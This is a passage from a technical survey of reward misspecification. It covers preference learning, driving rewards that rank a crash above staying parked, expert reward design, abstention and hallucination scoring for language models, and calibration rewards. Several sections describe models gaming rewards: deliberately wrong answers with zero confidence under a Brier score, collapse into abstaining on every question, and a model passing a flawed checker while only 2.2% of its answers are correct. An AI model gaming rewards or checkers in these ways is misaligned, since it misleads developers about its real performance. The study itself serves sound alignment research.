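Developers of language models face the same problem when they learn from people's choices between pairs of answers. A model's value is an average over many prompts, so it depends on how much better each answer is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example in which one model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, while another makes improvements worth 0.2 on each of two other prompts. The second model gives the better answer on two of the three prompts,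 but the first is far better on average. They prove that no algorithm using only error-free comparisons can always select the best available model.

Developers usually estimate how large differences are with the Boltzmann formula, here called the Bradley–Terry model. Whitfill and Slocum object that people would reject both a spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice nearly 100% of the time, so the formula would assign equal importance to correcting them. Most datasets also contain only one comparison per pair of answers, which isn't enough to estimate a percentage for that pair.

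They instead asked people how much they would pay to replace one answer with a better one, and collected over 25,000 judgments. The amounts clustered more tightly around the middle than the Bradley–Terry model implies. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56% lower squared error than a model trained on comparisons. That test favours the model trained on amounts, and the payments were hypothetical. Training on the amounts also improved results on separate benchmarks, which is better evidence. These included Arena-Hard, which measures how often judges prefer a model's answers.

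Comparisons may still be enough to find a policy close to the best. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes recent work on *distortion*, a measure of how much welfare people can lose when a program learns from their comparisons without knowing how strongly they prefer one option to another. The loss depends on the questions people answer, the rule for combining their answers and the policies the program can choose from.

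## Driving rewards: testing a ranking against people's judgments

A single comparison can show that a reward function is wrong, even though people's comparisons may leave it ambiguous which one is right. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) used this idea in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* to check reward functions that researchers had written for self-driving cars. They collected 19 publications and examined 10 of them closely, writing to the researchers for missing details.

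Knox and colleagues counted 13 of the 19 as using reward shaping. Some rewarded the car for staying near the middle of the lane, overtaking or steering straight. Another penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from someone behaving unpredictably. Of the 10 that Knox and colleagues examined closely, eight used shaping, and none of those eight separated it from the true reward or discussed a safeguard such as potential shaping. One research team did notice that its racing car missed the best line around the track partly because the reward kept pulling it towards the centre.

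### Parking or crashing

Knox and colleagues compared a run in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it stays parked. They assumed that people would prefer the car to stay parked, then estimated the undiscounted return of each run under nine of the ten rewards. They left out the tenth because a collision appeared impossible in its task. Seven of the nine rewards ranked the crash above staying parked.

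One of the seven comes from a 2019 paper by Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka, who trained a car to drive through a roundabout. Every tenth of a second, the car receives a reward equal to its speed in metres per second, up to a best speed of 5, minus 0.1. A collision subtracts 10, and leaving the lane subtracts 1. Knox and colleagues assumed a route of 125 metres and a time limit of 50 seconds.

| Run | Return |
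|---|---|
| Finish safely | 1,225 |
| Crash halfway | 601.5 |
| Stay parked | −50 |

At 5 metres per second, the car gains enough reward in about 0.2 seconds to offset the collision penalty. A policy that crashes on every trip therefore ranks far above one that never sets off. The penalty would have to exceed 661 to reverse this ranking.

Some of the returns were calculated using guesses, such as a route length of 1 km where the original researchers gave none. Knox and colleagues expect other reasonable guesses to lead to the same overall conclusions. They also point out that one of the seven rewards was for a racing video game, so real safety standards do not apply to it.

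### The crash rate a reward accepts

The other two rewards rank a crash below staying parked, but they may still accept far too many crashes. Knox and colleagues tested this with the same kind of break-even odds that fixed the value of the middle square in the corridor. If G is the return of a run and p is the probability of finishing safely, driving and staying parked are equally good when

G(idle) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash).

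The value of p that solves this equation is the *indifference point*. A car with a higher chance of finishing safely ranks above a parked one, and a car with a lower chance ranks below it.

Suppose staying parked returns 0, a safe drive 1 and a crash −10. If p is the probability of a safe drive, driving and staying parked rank equally when p − 10(1 − p) = 0. That gives p = 10/11, or one crash in 11 drives. If a full drive is 10 km, this is about 110 km per crash. Knox and colleagues count the drive that crashes as only half a drive, because the crash happens halfway, which gives 105 km.

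One of the two rewards, by Isele and colleagues, is for crossing an intersection. It gives −0.01 every fifth of a second, −10 for a collision and 1 for reaching the other side. A safe crossing of about 20 metres takes 4 seconds and returns 0.8. A crash halfway returns −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second limit returns −1. The indifference point is

p = (−1 + 10.1)/(0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835,

or about one crash in six crossings. This works out at 0.11 km per crash. The other reward, by Cai and colleagues, is for driving through crowds. Its indifference point is about 0.96, or one crash in 26 trips of 40 metres, which is 1.02 km per crash.

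For a human benchmark, Knox and colleagues used US crash rates for 2014–2015 from the AAA Foundation's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017). They took the highest rate of police-reported crashes per mile, that of drivers aged 16 and 17, and multiplied it by 37, an estimate of how much driving above the US legal alcohol limit raises the risk of a crash. None of the nine rewards requires safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Even under the strictest, by Cai and colleagues, a car that crashes about 2,000 times as often as such a driver would be acceptable.

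The benchmark is very rough. Police reports miss some crashes, and an intersection is more dangerous than an average stretch of road. But such errors are unlikely to account for a factor of 2,000.

The 2,000-fold gap implies that the drunk teenager drives roughly 2,000 km per crash, which is 100,000 crossings of 20 metres. To require that level of safety, Isele and colleagues would have to raise their collision penalty from 10 to about 180,000. A policy trained from scratch with such a penalty might learn never to move, because its early driving would be too dangerous. Knox and colleagues accept this objection but see it as a reason to change the training rather than the true reward. Designers could start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the policy's driving improves.

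The indifference point also depends on details that seem unrelated to safety, such as the time limit. Isele and colleagues used a 60-second limit at intersections where the car's view was blocked. With that limit, waiting returns −3 instead of −1, and if the other returns stay the same, the acceptable distance per crash falls from 0.11 to about 0.05 km. Readers often can't make this calculation, because only one of the ten papers gave its reward function, discount factor, step length and ending conditions in full.

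Even a sensible-looking part of a reward can fail to match people's preferences between lotteries. Suppose a car's reward is the fraction of the route it completes. A taxi service that drops every passenger off halfway then gets the same average score, 0.5, as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second service. They suggest expressing every outcome in money, which would at least put delays, fuel and injuries in the same unit. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020.

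### Designing by trial and error

Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight had trained an agent, watched what it did, adjusted the reward and tried again. Booth, Knox and colleagues report in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) that 92% of the 24 experts surveyed had designed their latest reward this way.

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 experts design rewards for Hungry-Thirsty, a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. The experts had to choose four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Of the experts, 97% added shaping, which means extra rewards meant to guide learning, even though a reward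 of 1 when the agent was not hungry and 0 otherwise would have matched the score exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it.

In 53% of cases, the best policy under the expert's final reward was wrong in at least one layout of the grid. One expert reasoned that it was best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, worst to be both, and better to be hungry than thirsty. The expert therefore set the reward to 1 for being neither, −1 for being both, 0.3 for being only hungry and −0.35 for being only thirsty. The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink forever.

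By a rough calculation, an agent earns less by fetching food nine steps away than by drinking for the same time. If it reaches the food without becoming thirsty, it earns 9 · 0.3 on the way, about 10 while it eats and −9 on the thirsty walk back. The total is about 3.7 in 28 steps, compared with 8.4 for drinking. The expert had ranked the four states sensibly, but the reward reversed the order of two policies. Most of the experts (83%) judged states one by one in this way, and only 30% mentioned how rewards would add up.

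Experts who designed rewards by trial and error also fitted them to particular algorithms. Booth and colleagues looked at 22 experts who had tried several rewards and whose final choice worked in the easy layouts. Of these, 15 had rejected a reward that, with at least one of three standard algorithms, did much better than their final choice.

In a separate experiment, they trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by the agents' true scores. They then changed one setting, trained new agents and measured how well the two rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave an agreement of 0.07. That change can itself alter how a reward function ranks policies. But agreement was only 0.11 when they changed just the learning rate, which has no effect on how a reward function ranks policies. A designer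 who judges a reward function by watching one agent may therefore learn more about the agent than about the reward function.

### Scoring agreement with a person

A designer can avoid this problem by checking the ranking directly, without training anything. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced a score for this purpose, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. A trajectory is a run. A person compares pairs of runs, or of lotteries over runs, and the designer works out how the reward ranks the same pairs. The score is

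(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs in the same order in the person's ranking and the reward's, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and −1 means every pair is reversed. Unlike distances between rewards, the score can be computed without a true reward.

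Muslimani and colleagues give a driving example with three runs and one lottery:

| Option | Return | Person's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Finish safely | 10 | 1st |
| 90% chance of finishing, 10% of crashing | 4 | 3rd |
| Stay parked | 0 | 2nd |
| Crash | −50 | 4th |

The reward ranks five of the six pairs the same way the person does. It differs on whether the risky drive is better than staying parked, so its score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Without the lottery, the reward would score a perfect 1, because it puts the three runs in the same order as the person does.

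The score does not measure how serious a disagreement is. For example, a threshold reward that gives 1 to any run without a crash and 0 to a crash ties staying parked with finishing safely. It agrees with the person on the other five pairs, so it scores 5/√(6 · 5), or about 0.91. That is much higher than 0.67, even though a car can get the full reward by staying parked.

Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged. So does potential shaping, provided both options in each pair have the same distribution over starting states. If those distributions differ, some choice of potential can reverse the pair's order. Adding a constant to every reward also leaves the score unchanged in the endless tasks that Muslimani and colleagues analyse, but not always in tasks that end, such as car journeys.

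### Does the score help designers?

Muslimani and colleagues tested the score on 11 people with reinforcement learning experience, again using Hungry-Thirsty. Each participant saw an expert's ranking of 12 runs and then repeatedly chose which of two reward functions fit that ranking better. In some rounds they saw only the reward functions, and in others they also saw the scores, with or without a chart comparing the rankings.

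The right answer was the reward that trained better agents. For example, two candidates differed only in the reward for being hungry but not thirsty. Agents trained with a reward of 0 for that state averaged 31.6 steps without hunger, while those trained with 1.5 averaged 1.2.

| Information shown | Correct choices | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| With scores | 93% | 1.96 |
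| With scores and chart | 95% | 1.83 |

The test favoured the scores because the "expert" ranking came from the task's own measure of success, which Muslimani and colleagues also used to decide which choices were correct. The study therefore shows that people can make good use of an accurate score, but not that a real expert's judgments would produce one. Participants also seemed to decide faster with the scores, though the difference was not statistically significant and the comparison left out the time needed to rank the runs.

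*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) later used real human judgments and a harder task. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft must land between two flags, and its reward is a weighted sum of eight features. One of the researchers compared 148 pairs of video clips, and the participants saw 15 of them. The 11 participants, again people who work with reinforcement learning, then set the eight weights. All could see the return of each run under their current weights, and six also saw the score.

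Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time when participants had the score and 20% when they didn't. Participants with the score also reported a 30% lower workload. The difference in landings was statistically significant, but the groups were very small. The average and standard error for the group without the score match those of one complete success and four complete failures. Tuning remained slow in both groups, averaging 44 changes to the weights with the score and 50 without it.

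Muslimani and colleagues therefore had a program learn the weights. The score changes in jumps, which makes it hard to optimise gradually, so they replaced each pair's +1 or −1 with tanh(α · difference in return), a smooth curve between the same limits. Using the 148 comparisons, the program found rewards that led to a 70% landing rate, about the same as the rate for participants who saw the score. The reward supplied with Lunar Lander led to a 100% landing rate.

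They also used the method in the racing game Gran Turismo 7 to learn one reward for aggressive driving and another for timid driving. The aggressive reward had a large weight on overtaking and almost no penalty for collisions, while the timid one had no reward for overtaking and a large collision penalty. The drivers trained on each reward drove in the intended style.

### Reversals outside the sample

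A perfect score on a sample does not rule out reversals elsewhere. The reward with returns of 1, 0 and −10 scores a perfect 1 on the driving example, because the risky drive is worth 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 and so ranks below staying parked. But it still ranks a car that crashes once in 12 drives above a parked one. Adding a lottery with a 5% chance of a crash to the sample would reveal this kind of reversal. If the designer then made the penalty just large enough to rank that lottery below staying parked, a lottery with a 4% chance of a crash would reveal another. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all randomised policies, only an equivalent or trivial reward avoids every reversal.

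An indifference point is more informative than a few fixed comparisons because it gives the exact crash rate at which the ranking changes. But it covers only one trade-off, so a reward could have the right indifference point for crashes and still give too high a rank to policies that speed or frighten passengers.

Muslimani and colleagues warn that runs from one part of the environment can miss disagreement in another, and recommend choosing runs that differ widely. In Hungry-Thirsty, scores from 12 runs had an average correlation of 0.83 with scores from 1,200. This suggests that a small sample can be enough, but they sampled both sets the same way, so both may miss the strange behaviour that a fully trained agent discovers.

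The environment also affects whether a reward ranks the right policy best. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, the right policy came out best under 83% of the rewards in Booth and colleagues' study, but this fell to 47% when they were in opposite corners. A designer who tested only the easy layouts would have missed many of the failures. To expose such failures, the method in *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) looks for environments where the current reward encourages bad behaviour and shows them to the designer. In He and Dragan's study, 14 robotics experts revised driving rewards over four rounds. The researchers judged the results with seven checks for faults such as collisions and leaving the road, which they deliberately kept out of the reward.

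Language models now do much of this trial and error, writing a reward as computer code, training a policy on it and revising the code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares several of these systems, including CARD. Before training on a new reward, CARD checks whether it ranks successful runs from earlier rounds above failed ones. This saves computing time but has the same limitation, since training on the new reward may produce behaviour unlike anything in the earlier runs.

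Two of the researchers also watched videos of the trained policies. On tasks with a simulated humanoid robot, 9 of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the researchers judged all nine unnatural. Two hand-written policies earned about as much by hopping backwards or rocking on the spot.

Raters' judgments of whether a robot had completed its task correlated with benchmark scores at 0.78 for simple arm movements, but only 0.36 for tasks that involved helping a patient. One robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. Someone ranking video clips could easily miss this, because force is hard to see.

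## Grading a language model: when guessing beats admitting ignorance

The indifference point for a self-driving car weighs driving against staying parked. A language model has a similar choice with every question, because it can answer or reply that it doesn't know. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −λ and abstaining scores 0. If the chance of being right is p, answering is worth

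p − λ(1 − p)

on average, which is above 0 exactly when p > λ/(1 + λ). Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, call this Chow's threshold, after a 1970 paper by Chow. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, and a penalty of 3 gives 75%. With no penalty the threshold is 0, so any guess with some chance of being right is worth making.

Suppose a test has 60 easy questions, which a model gets right 90% of the time, and 40 hard ones, which it gets right 20% of the time.

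| Policy | λ = 0 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 62 | 52.5 | 24 | −52 |
| Abstain on the hard questions | 54 | 52.5 | 48 | 36 |
| Abstain on everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Answering the hard questions adds 8 right answers and 32 wrong ones, which changes the score by 8 − 32λ. The order of the first two policies therefore flips at λ = 0.25, where the threshold equals the 20% chance of being right. Scoring with no penalty and scoring with a penalty of 1 are therefore a hackable pair. Penalties of 1 and 3 are also a hackable pair, because answering everything scores higher than answering nothing when the penalty is 1 but lower when it is 3.

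### Tests that reward a guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this arithmetic helps explain *hallucinations*, the plausible falsehoods that language models state confidently. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) sets out the argument more fully.

Hallucination starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word of a large body of text. The model can learn spelling from patterns in the text, but no pattern predicts a person's birthday. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that the hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors.

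Later training could teach the model to abstain in such cases. But developers choose models and methods by their scores on standard tests, and most of those tests count an abstention as a wrong answer. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong. It is still slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, which abstains often and makes far fewer errors.

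Kalai and colleagues argue that even better models won't know all the answers, because some questions, such as those about unlisted birthdays, will always be impossible to answer. Researchers could add special tests for hallucination, as some have, but Kalai and colleagues think the many tests that reward guessing would outweigh these. They want to change the scoring of the main tests instead.

Choosing the penalty is harder, since a made-up weight limit for a lift does more damage than a made-up acronym. Kalai and colleagues propose an *open rubric*, which puts the scoring rule in the question itself. The rule might deduct 3 points for an error, or give abstaining 75% of the credit for a right answer. Both versions rank policies the same way. Subtracting 0.75 from scores of 1, 0.75 and 0 for right, abstain and wrong, then dividing by 0.25, gives 1, 0 and −3, and a positive affine transformation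 like this one does not change the ranking.

The experiment tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all from 2025, with and without a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers conflict. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Under open rubrics, it improved every model's score at every penalty, although with no penalty it picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. These results support the claim about what developers have reason to adopt, but the experiment did not test what happens when developers train a model on such scores.

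### Do models follow a stated penalty?

A stated rule can work only if the model acts on it. The four models abstained more as the penalty rose. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of smaller open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using thresholds stated in Kalai and colleagues' wording, and found no such response.

At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the rate to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have produced many more abstentions, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, it fell by 5.5 points. In the worst case, a model's decisions on 40% of the questions were inconsistent with any fixed estimate of its chance of being right, for instance because it abstained on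 a question at a low threshold but answered it at a higher one.

To check whether the models were following the rule but misjudging their own knowledge, Moon gave them a candidate answer and its probability of being right, so they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold.

A high abstention rate is therefore poor evidence that a model responds to the penalty for errors. Larger models respond more, but not reliably. Moon cites work by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%.

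### Training that ends in silence

Che and colleagues show that training a model on the penalty can make it abstain on every question, including those it can answer, although in principle the training should make it follow the rule.

In the example with a penalty of 3, answering is worth 0.6 points on an easy question and −2.2 on a hard one. The best policy answers only the easy questions and scores 36, but a model that starts by answering everything scores −52. Its losses on hard questions outweigh its gains on easy ones, so if the same internal settings control whether it answers both kinds, training makes it less likely to answer either.

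The model should then start answering easy questions again, but the training signal to do so weakens as the model answers less often. Write the chance of answering as σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), where training adjusts v. The gradient of the average reward with respect to v equals the gain from answering multiplied by σ(v)(1 − σ(v)). This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. Developers usually add a *KL penalty*, which penalizes the model for drifting away from its starting version, but the penalty's gradient contains the same factor, so it weakens too. Meanwhile the average score rises from −52 towards 0, so the model appears to be improving.

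In Che and colleagues' analysis, the collapse needs three conditions. Answering everything must lose points on average, which happens in the example once the penalty exceeds about 1.63. Decisions on different questions must depend on a shared signal with a limited range. The model must also try abstaining during training. If each question had its own setting, the model would learn something close to Chow's rule. In a real model with 1.5 billion parameters, the penalty led the model, within ten training steps, to abstain on questions it could still solve. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model eventually started answering again, as the theory predicts.

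A common training method can also change the penalty. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to a question, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the rewards' standard deviation. Suppose a group contains one answer and seven abstentions. The answer's adjusted reward is √7, or about 2.65, if it is right and earns 1, and −2.65 if it is wrong and earns −4.5. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in size between the reward and the penalty, so when answers are rare the model trains as if the penalty were 1. The designer wanted the model to answer only when its chance of being right was above 82%, but training encourages any answer with a better than even chance.

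Penalties can also stop a model from improving. Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, trained models on mathematics problems with a strict length limit, which let a model avoid the penalty by running out of space. A model makes fewer attempts as long as its success rate on them is below λ/(1 + λ), where λ is the penalty, but it needs attempts to learn. In one version of their simplified model, with a penalty of 1, a solver initially succeeds on 20% of its attempts. If it starts by attempting half the problems, it eventually solves them all, but if it starts with a quarter, it gradually stops making attempts and its success rate stalls at about 31%. With no penalty, it eventually solves every problem from any starting point.

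The difference comes from groups in which no response is correct. Under right-or-wrong scoring, every response in such a group earns 0, so the model learns nothing from it. When wrong answers are penalized, abstentions score higher than wrong answers, so the model learns to abstain without having seen a correct answer.

### Deciding after training

Chen and Li therefore train on right-or-wrong scores, freeze the model and add a filter. The filter looks at the tokens (pieces of words) to which the model gave the lowest probability, and withholds the answer if their average probability is too low. A set of questions with known answers determines the cut-off. On one set of problems, an 8-billion-parameter model gave these results:

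| Method | Right | Wrong | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 28.6% | 10.6% | 18.0 |
| Trained with a penalty of 1 | 29.4% | 10.2% | 19.2 |
| Trained on right or wrong, then filtered | 33.9% | 7.1% | 26.8 |

The last column shows the score with a penalty of 1. The model trained on that score did worse on it than the model trained on a reward favouring guesses. The filter alone doesn't explain this. When Chen and Li applied the same kind of filter to the models trained with penalties or an option to abstain, right-or-wrong training still did better in all 12 comparisons at this length limit.

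Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, also had more success with a separate component. They found no consistent gains from several ways of training a 14-billion-parameter model to answer or abstain. They then trained a selector to estimate whether the original model's answer was right. Compared with a filter based on that model's own confidence, the selector raised the share of TriviaQA questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. The selector had an advantage because it was trained on 2,000 questions and the answering models on 504. On a second test, NQ-Open, the selector beat the filter but scored below a policy of always abstaining.

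### Rewards for honest confidence

A reward can also train the model to state its confidence, and the user can then apply any threshold. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards of this kind. The model gives an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1, and receives f(c) if the answer is right and g(c) if it is wrong.

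A badly chosen reward can favor deliberate errors. The *Brier score* gives −(1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, where c is the model's stated confidence. If an answer has probability p of being right, the best report is c = p, which scores −p(1 − p) on average. This is −0.25 at p = 0.5 but 0 at p = 0. A model could therefore score higher by replacing an honest attempt with a deliberately wrong answer and stating a confidence of 0.

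Adding 1 point for a right answer can fix this, depending on the weight k of the Brier score:

| Chance of being right | Brier score only | 1 point plus Brier, k = 1 | 1 point plus Brier, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −0.19 | 0.06 | −0.13 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

With k = 1, a model that honestly reports its chance p of being right has an expected reward of p², so a better chance of being right always increases its expected reward. With k = 2, a deliberately wrong answer has a higher expected reward than any attempt whose chance of being right is between 0 and 0.5.

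Tan and colleagues call a reward *non-hackable* if it meets three requirements. Higher confidence must raise the reward for right answers and lower it for wrong ones, the honest report must be the best one, and its expected reward must rise with the chance of being right. They prove that a weak version of these, which allows ties, holds exactly when

f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c ≤ 0 for every c, and f ≥ g at the lowest confidence.

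The equality follows from honesty. A small change in confidence from c = p must not raise the expected score, so p · f′(p) + (1 − p) · g′(p) = 0. The last condition concerns effort, because the value of an honest report rises with p at the rate f(p) − g(p). Since f never falls and g never rises, this rate is smallest at the lowest confidence, and the condition only needs to be checked there. With the weighted Brier score, f(0) = 1 − k and g(0) = 0, so k can be at most 1. A logarithmic score fails at any weight, because its penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches 0.

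These rewards are closely related to penalties for wrong answers. Suppose someone draws a threshold t at random after the model has replied, and counts the answer only if the model's confidence c is above t. A right answer that counts earns 1, and a wrong one earns −t/(1 − t). Averaging over thresholds with weight 2(1 − t) gives 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, which is the k = 1 reward. The model never has to interpret a stated threshold, because the same confidence is used for every threshold.

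In Tan and colleagues' experiments, models trained on hackable rewards gamed them on some questions, while non-hackable rewards were harder to game. Che and colleagues propose the same kind of non-hackable reward to prevent the collapse into silence. The slope of the Brier score at confidence c is 2(p − c), which doesn't vanish as c approaches 0. In their experiments, this reward increased the number of questions answered and improved accuracy and calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success.

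"Non-hackable" is narrower here than in Skalse and colleagues' definition because it concerns only the model's best response to each question. The k = 1 reward can still rank a less accurate model above a more accurate one. A model with a 55% chance of being right on every question earns about 0.30 per question if it is honest. A model that is certain of half the answers and has no chance on the rest earns 0.5, although it is right only 50% of the time.

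### Partial credit

In *Knowing When to Ask*, Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026) compared right-or-wrong rewards with rewards that give partial credit and found little difference on average. They trained two versions of a 3-billion-parameter model to use search and calculation tools. One version earned 1 for an exact match with the reference answer and 0 otherwise, while the other earned a score based on the words its answer shared with the reference. On five tests graded by exact match, the first averaged 48.0 and the second 48.2.

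The averages combine gains on some tasks with losses on others. Partial credit raised the result from 40.4 to 41.6 on one set of factual questions and from 21.1 to 22.9 on another, but lowered it on school mathematics and financial tables. If the right answer is "12.5 million", the wrong answer "13.5 million" earns half the credit because it shares one of two words.

In *R3S* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues trained a model to translate mathematics problems as well as solve them, and compared two ways of scoring the translations. Right-or-wrong scoring gave a translation 1 if at least one of six attempts to solve the translated problem succeeded. Graded scoring gave only half credit if the success rate was at least 0.2 below the rate for the original problem. Right-or-wrong scoring did slightly better, with an average accuracy of 47.4% against 46.8%. Liu and colleagues suggest that noise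 explains the result. With six attempts at each version of a problem and a true success rate of 50%, the difference between the two measured rates has a standard error of about 0.29, larger than the 0.2 threshold.

Partial credit can change which answer is best when the model is unsure. Suppose a question asks for a person's name, and the answer is Paul Smith with probability 0.4, John Brown with 0.35 and John Green with 0.25. Under exact matching, "Paul Smith" is the best answer. If each matching name gets half a point, "Paul Smith" still has an expected score of 0.4, but "John Brown" has 0.35 + 0.25/2 = 0.475 because it gets half credit when the answer is John Green. As in the corridor, which gamble is better depends on the sizes of the gaps between the outcomes' rewards. A model that knew every answer would get full marks under both rewards, so partial credit would not change the best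 policy, though it could still reorder the policies below it.

Other changes to the reward affect only how easily the model learns. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) started with a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. It then changed the reward for abstaining to 1 − 2p, where p is the share of right answers among the model's attempts at that question. The average reward for answering is 2p − 1, so abstaining is still better exactly when p is below 0.5. With p fixed for each question, the new reward ranks policies the same way as the old one and only doubles the gap between answering and abstaining. Yet accuracy was 0.76 points lower. On hard questions, the reward for abstaining raises the group's average reward, so GRPO gives less weight to the rare right answers. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the difference may be due to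 chance.

Right-or-wrong rewards are hardest to learn from when success is rare. If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem, about 89% of groups of six attempts contain no right answer for it to imitate. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, recommends partial credit when the reward is stuck at zero, which may also change how policies are ranked. Liu and colleagues kept the scoring the same and used hints. When every attempt at a problem in a language other than English failed, they showed the model the opening of one of its own correct English solutions and let it try again. This produced at least one right answer for roughly 70–80% of those problems. Adding the hints to a simpler version of their training raised average accuracy from 44.1% to 46.5% on tests without hints.

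## How much a reversal costs

Right-or-wrong rewards for language models usually come from an automatic checker, and checkers make mistakes. Code can pass every available test and still fail on inputs the tests leave out. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study what happens when a model trains on such a checker. The proxy reward is whether the checker accepts an answer, and the true reward is whether the answer is correct. They assume the checker accepts every correct answer, so its only mistakes are accepting wrong ones.

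Training raises the share of answers that the checker accepts, which tends to add correct ones, but it can also change the mix of correct and wrong answers among those accepted. Suppose the checker accepts half of a model's answers at first and a fifth of those are wrong, so 40% of all answers are correct. If acceptance rises to 90% but 70% of the accepted answers are now wrong, only 27% of all answers are correct. Moya and colleagues prove that correctness falls whenever the loss from the changing mix outweighs the gain from higher acceptance. In a small simulated task, the effect of training depended heavily on the starting mix. Correctness rose throughout training when 10% of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, rose and then fell when 30% were wrong, and fell from the beginning when half were wrong.

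In a test with a small language model, 99.4% of the model's answers were accepted at the end of training, but only 2.2% were correct. This could not have been detected from the training records, because they look the same whichever accepted answers are wrong. When Moya and colleagues checked a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to adjust the training, 95.2% of the model's answers were correct.

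This checker and true correctness form a hackable pair, but so do two rewards that differ only by a rounding error. To tell such cases apart, we need to know how much true reward we can lose from a reversal.

### A bound from the error at each step

Suppose the proxy never differs from the true reward by more than ε at any step. Over a whole run, the differences add up to at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ), so no policy's value can differ by more than that. Let J be the value under the true reward and Ĵ the value under the proxy, and let π* and π̂ be the best policies under each. Then

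J(π*) ≤ Ĵ(π*) + ε/(1 − γ) ≤ Ĵ(π̂) + ε/(1 − γ) ≤ J(π̂) + 2ε/(1 − γ).

The middle step holds because no policy has a higher proxy value than π̂. Training perfectly on the proxy therefore loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) of true value. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this limit is 2, while rewards of up to 1 can total 100. The same reasoning limits the true value lost in any other reversal.

The loss can equal the bound. If one option has a true reward of 0.52 per step and another has 0.50, underestimating the first by 0.01 and overestimating the second by 0.01 makes them tie at 0.51. A learner that chooses the second option then loses 0.02 per step, or 2 in total.

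A loss of 2 out of 100 can be large, because many tasks offer far less than 100. Suppose the only true reward is 0.5 for reaching a goal after 100 steps, which is worth 0.5 · 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.18. The proxy adds 0.01 for every step before the goal. Under the proxy, going to the goal is worth about 0.82 and wandering forever is worth 1. An agent that maximizes the proxy therefore never reaches the goal and loses all of the 0.18, which is still well within the bound of 2.

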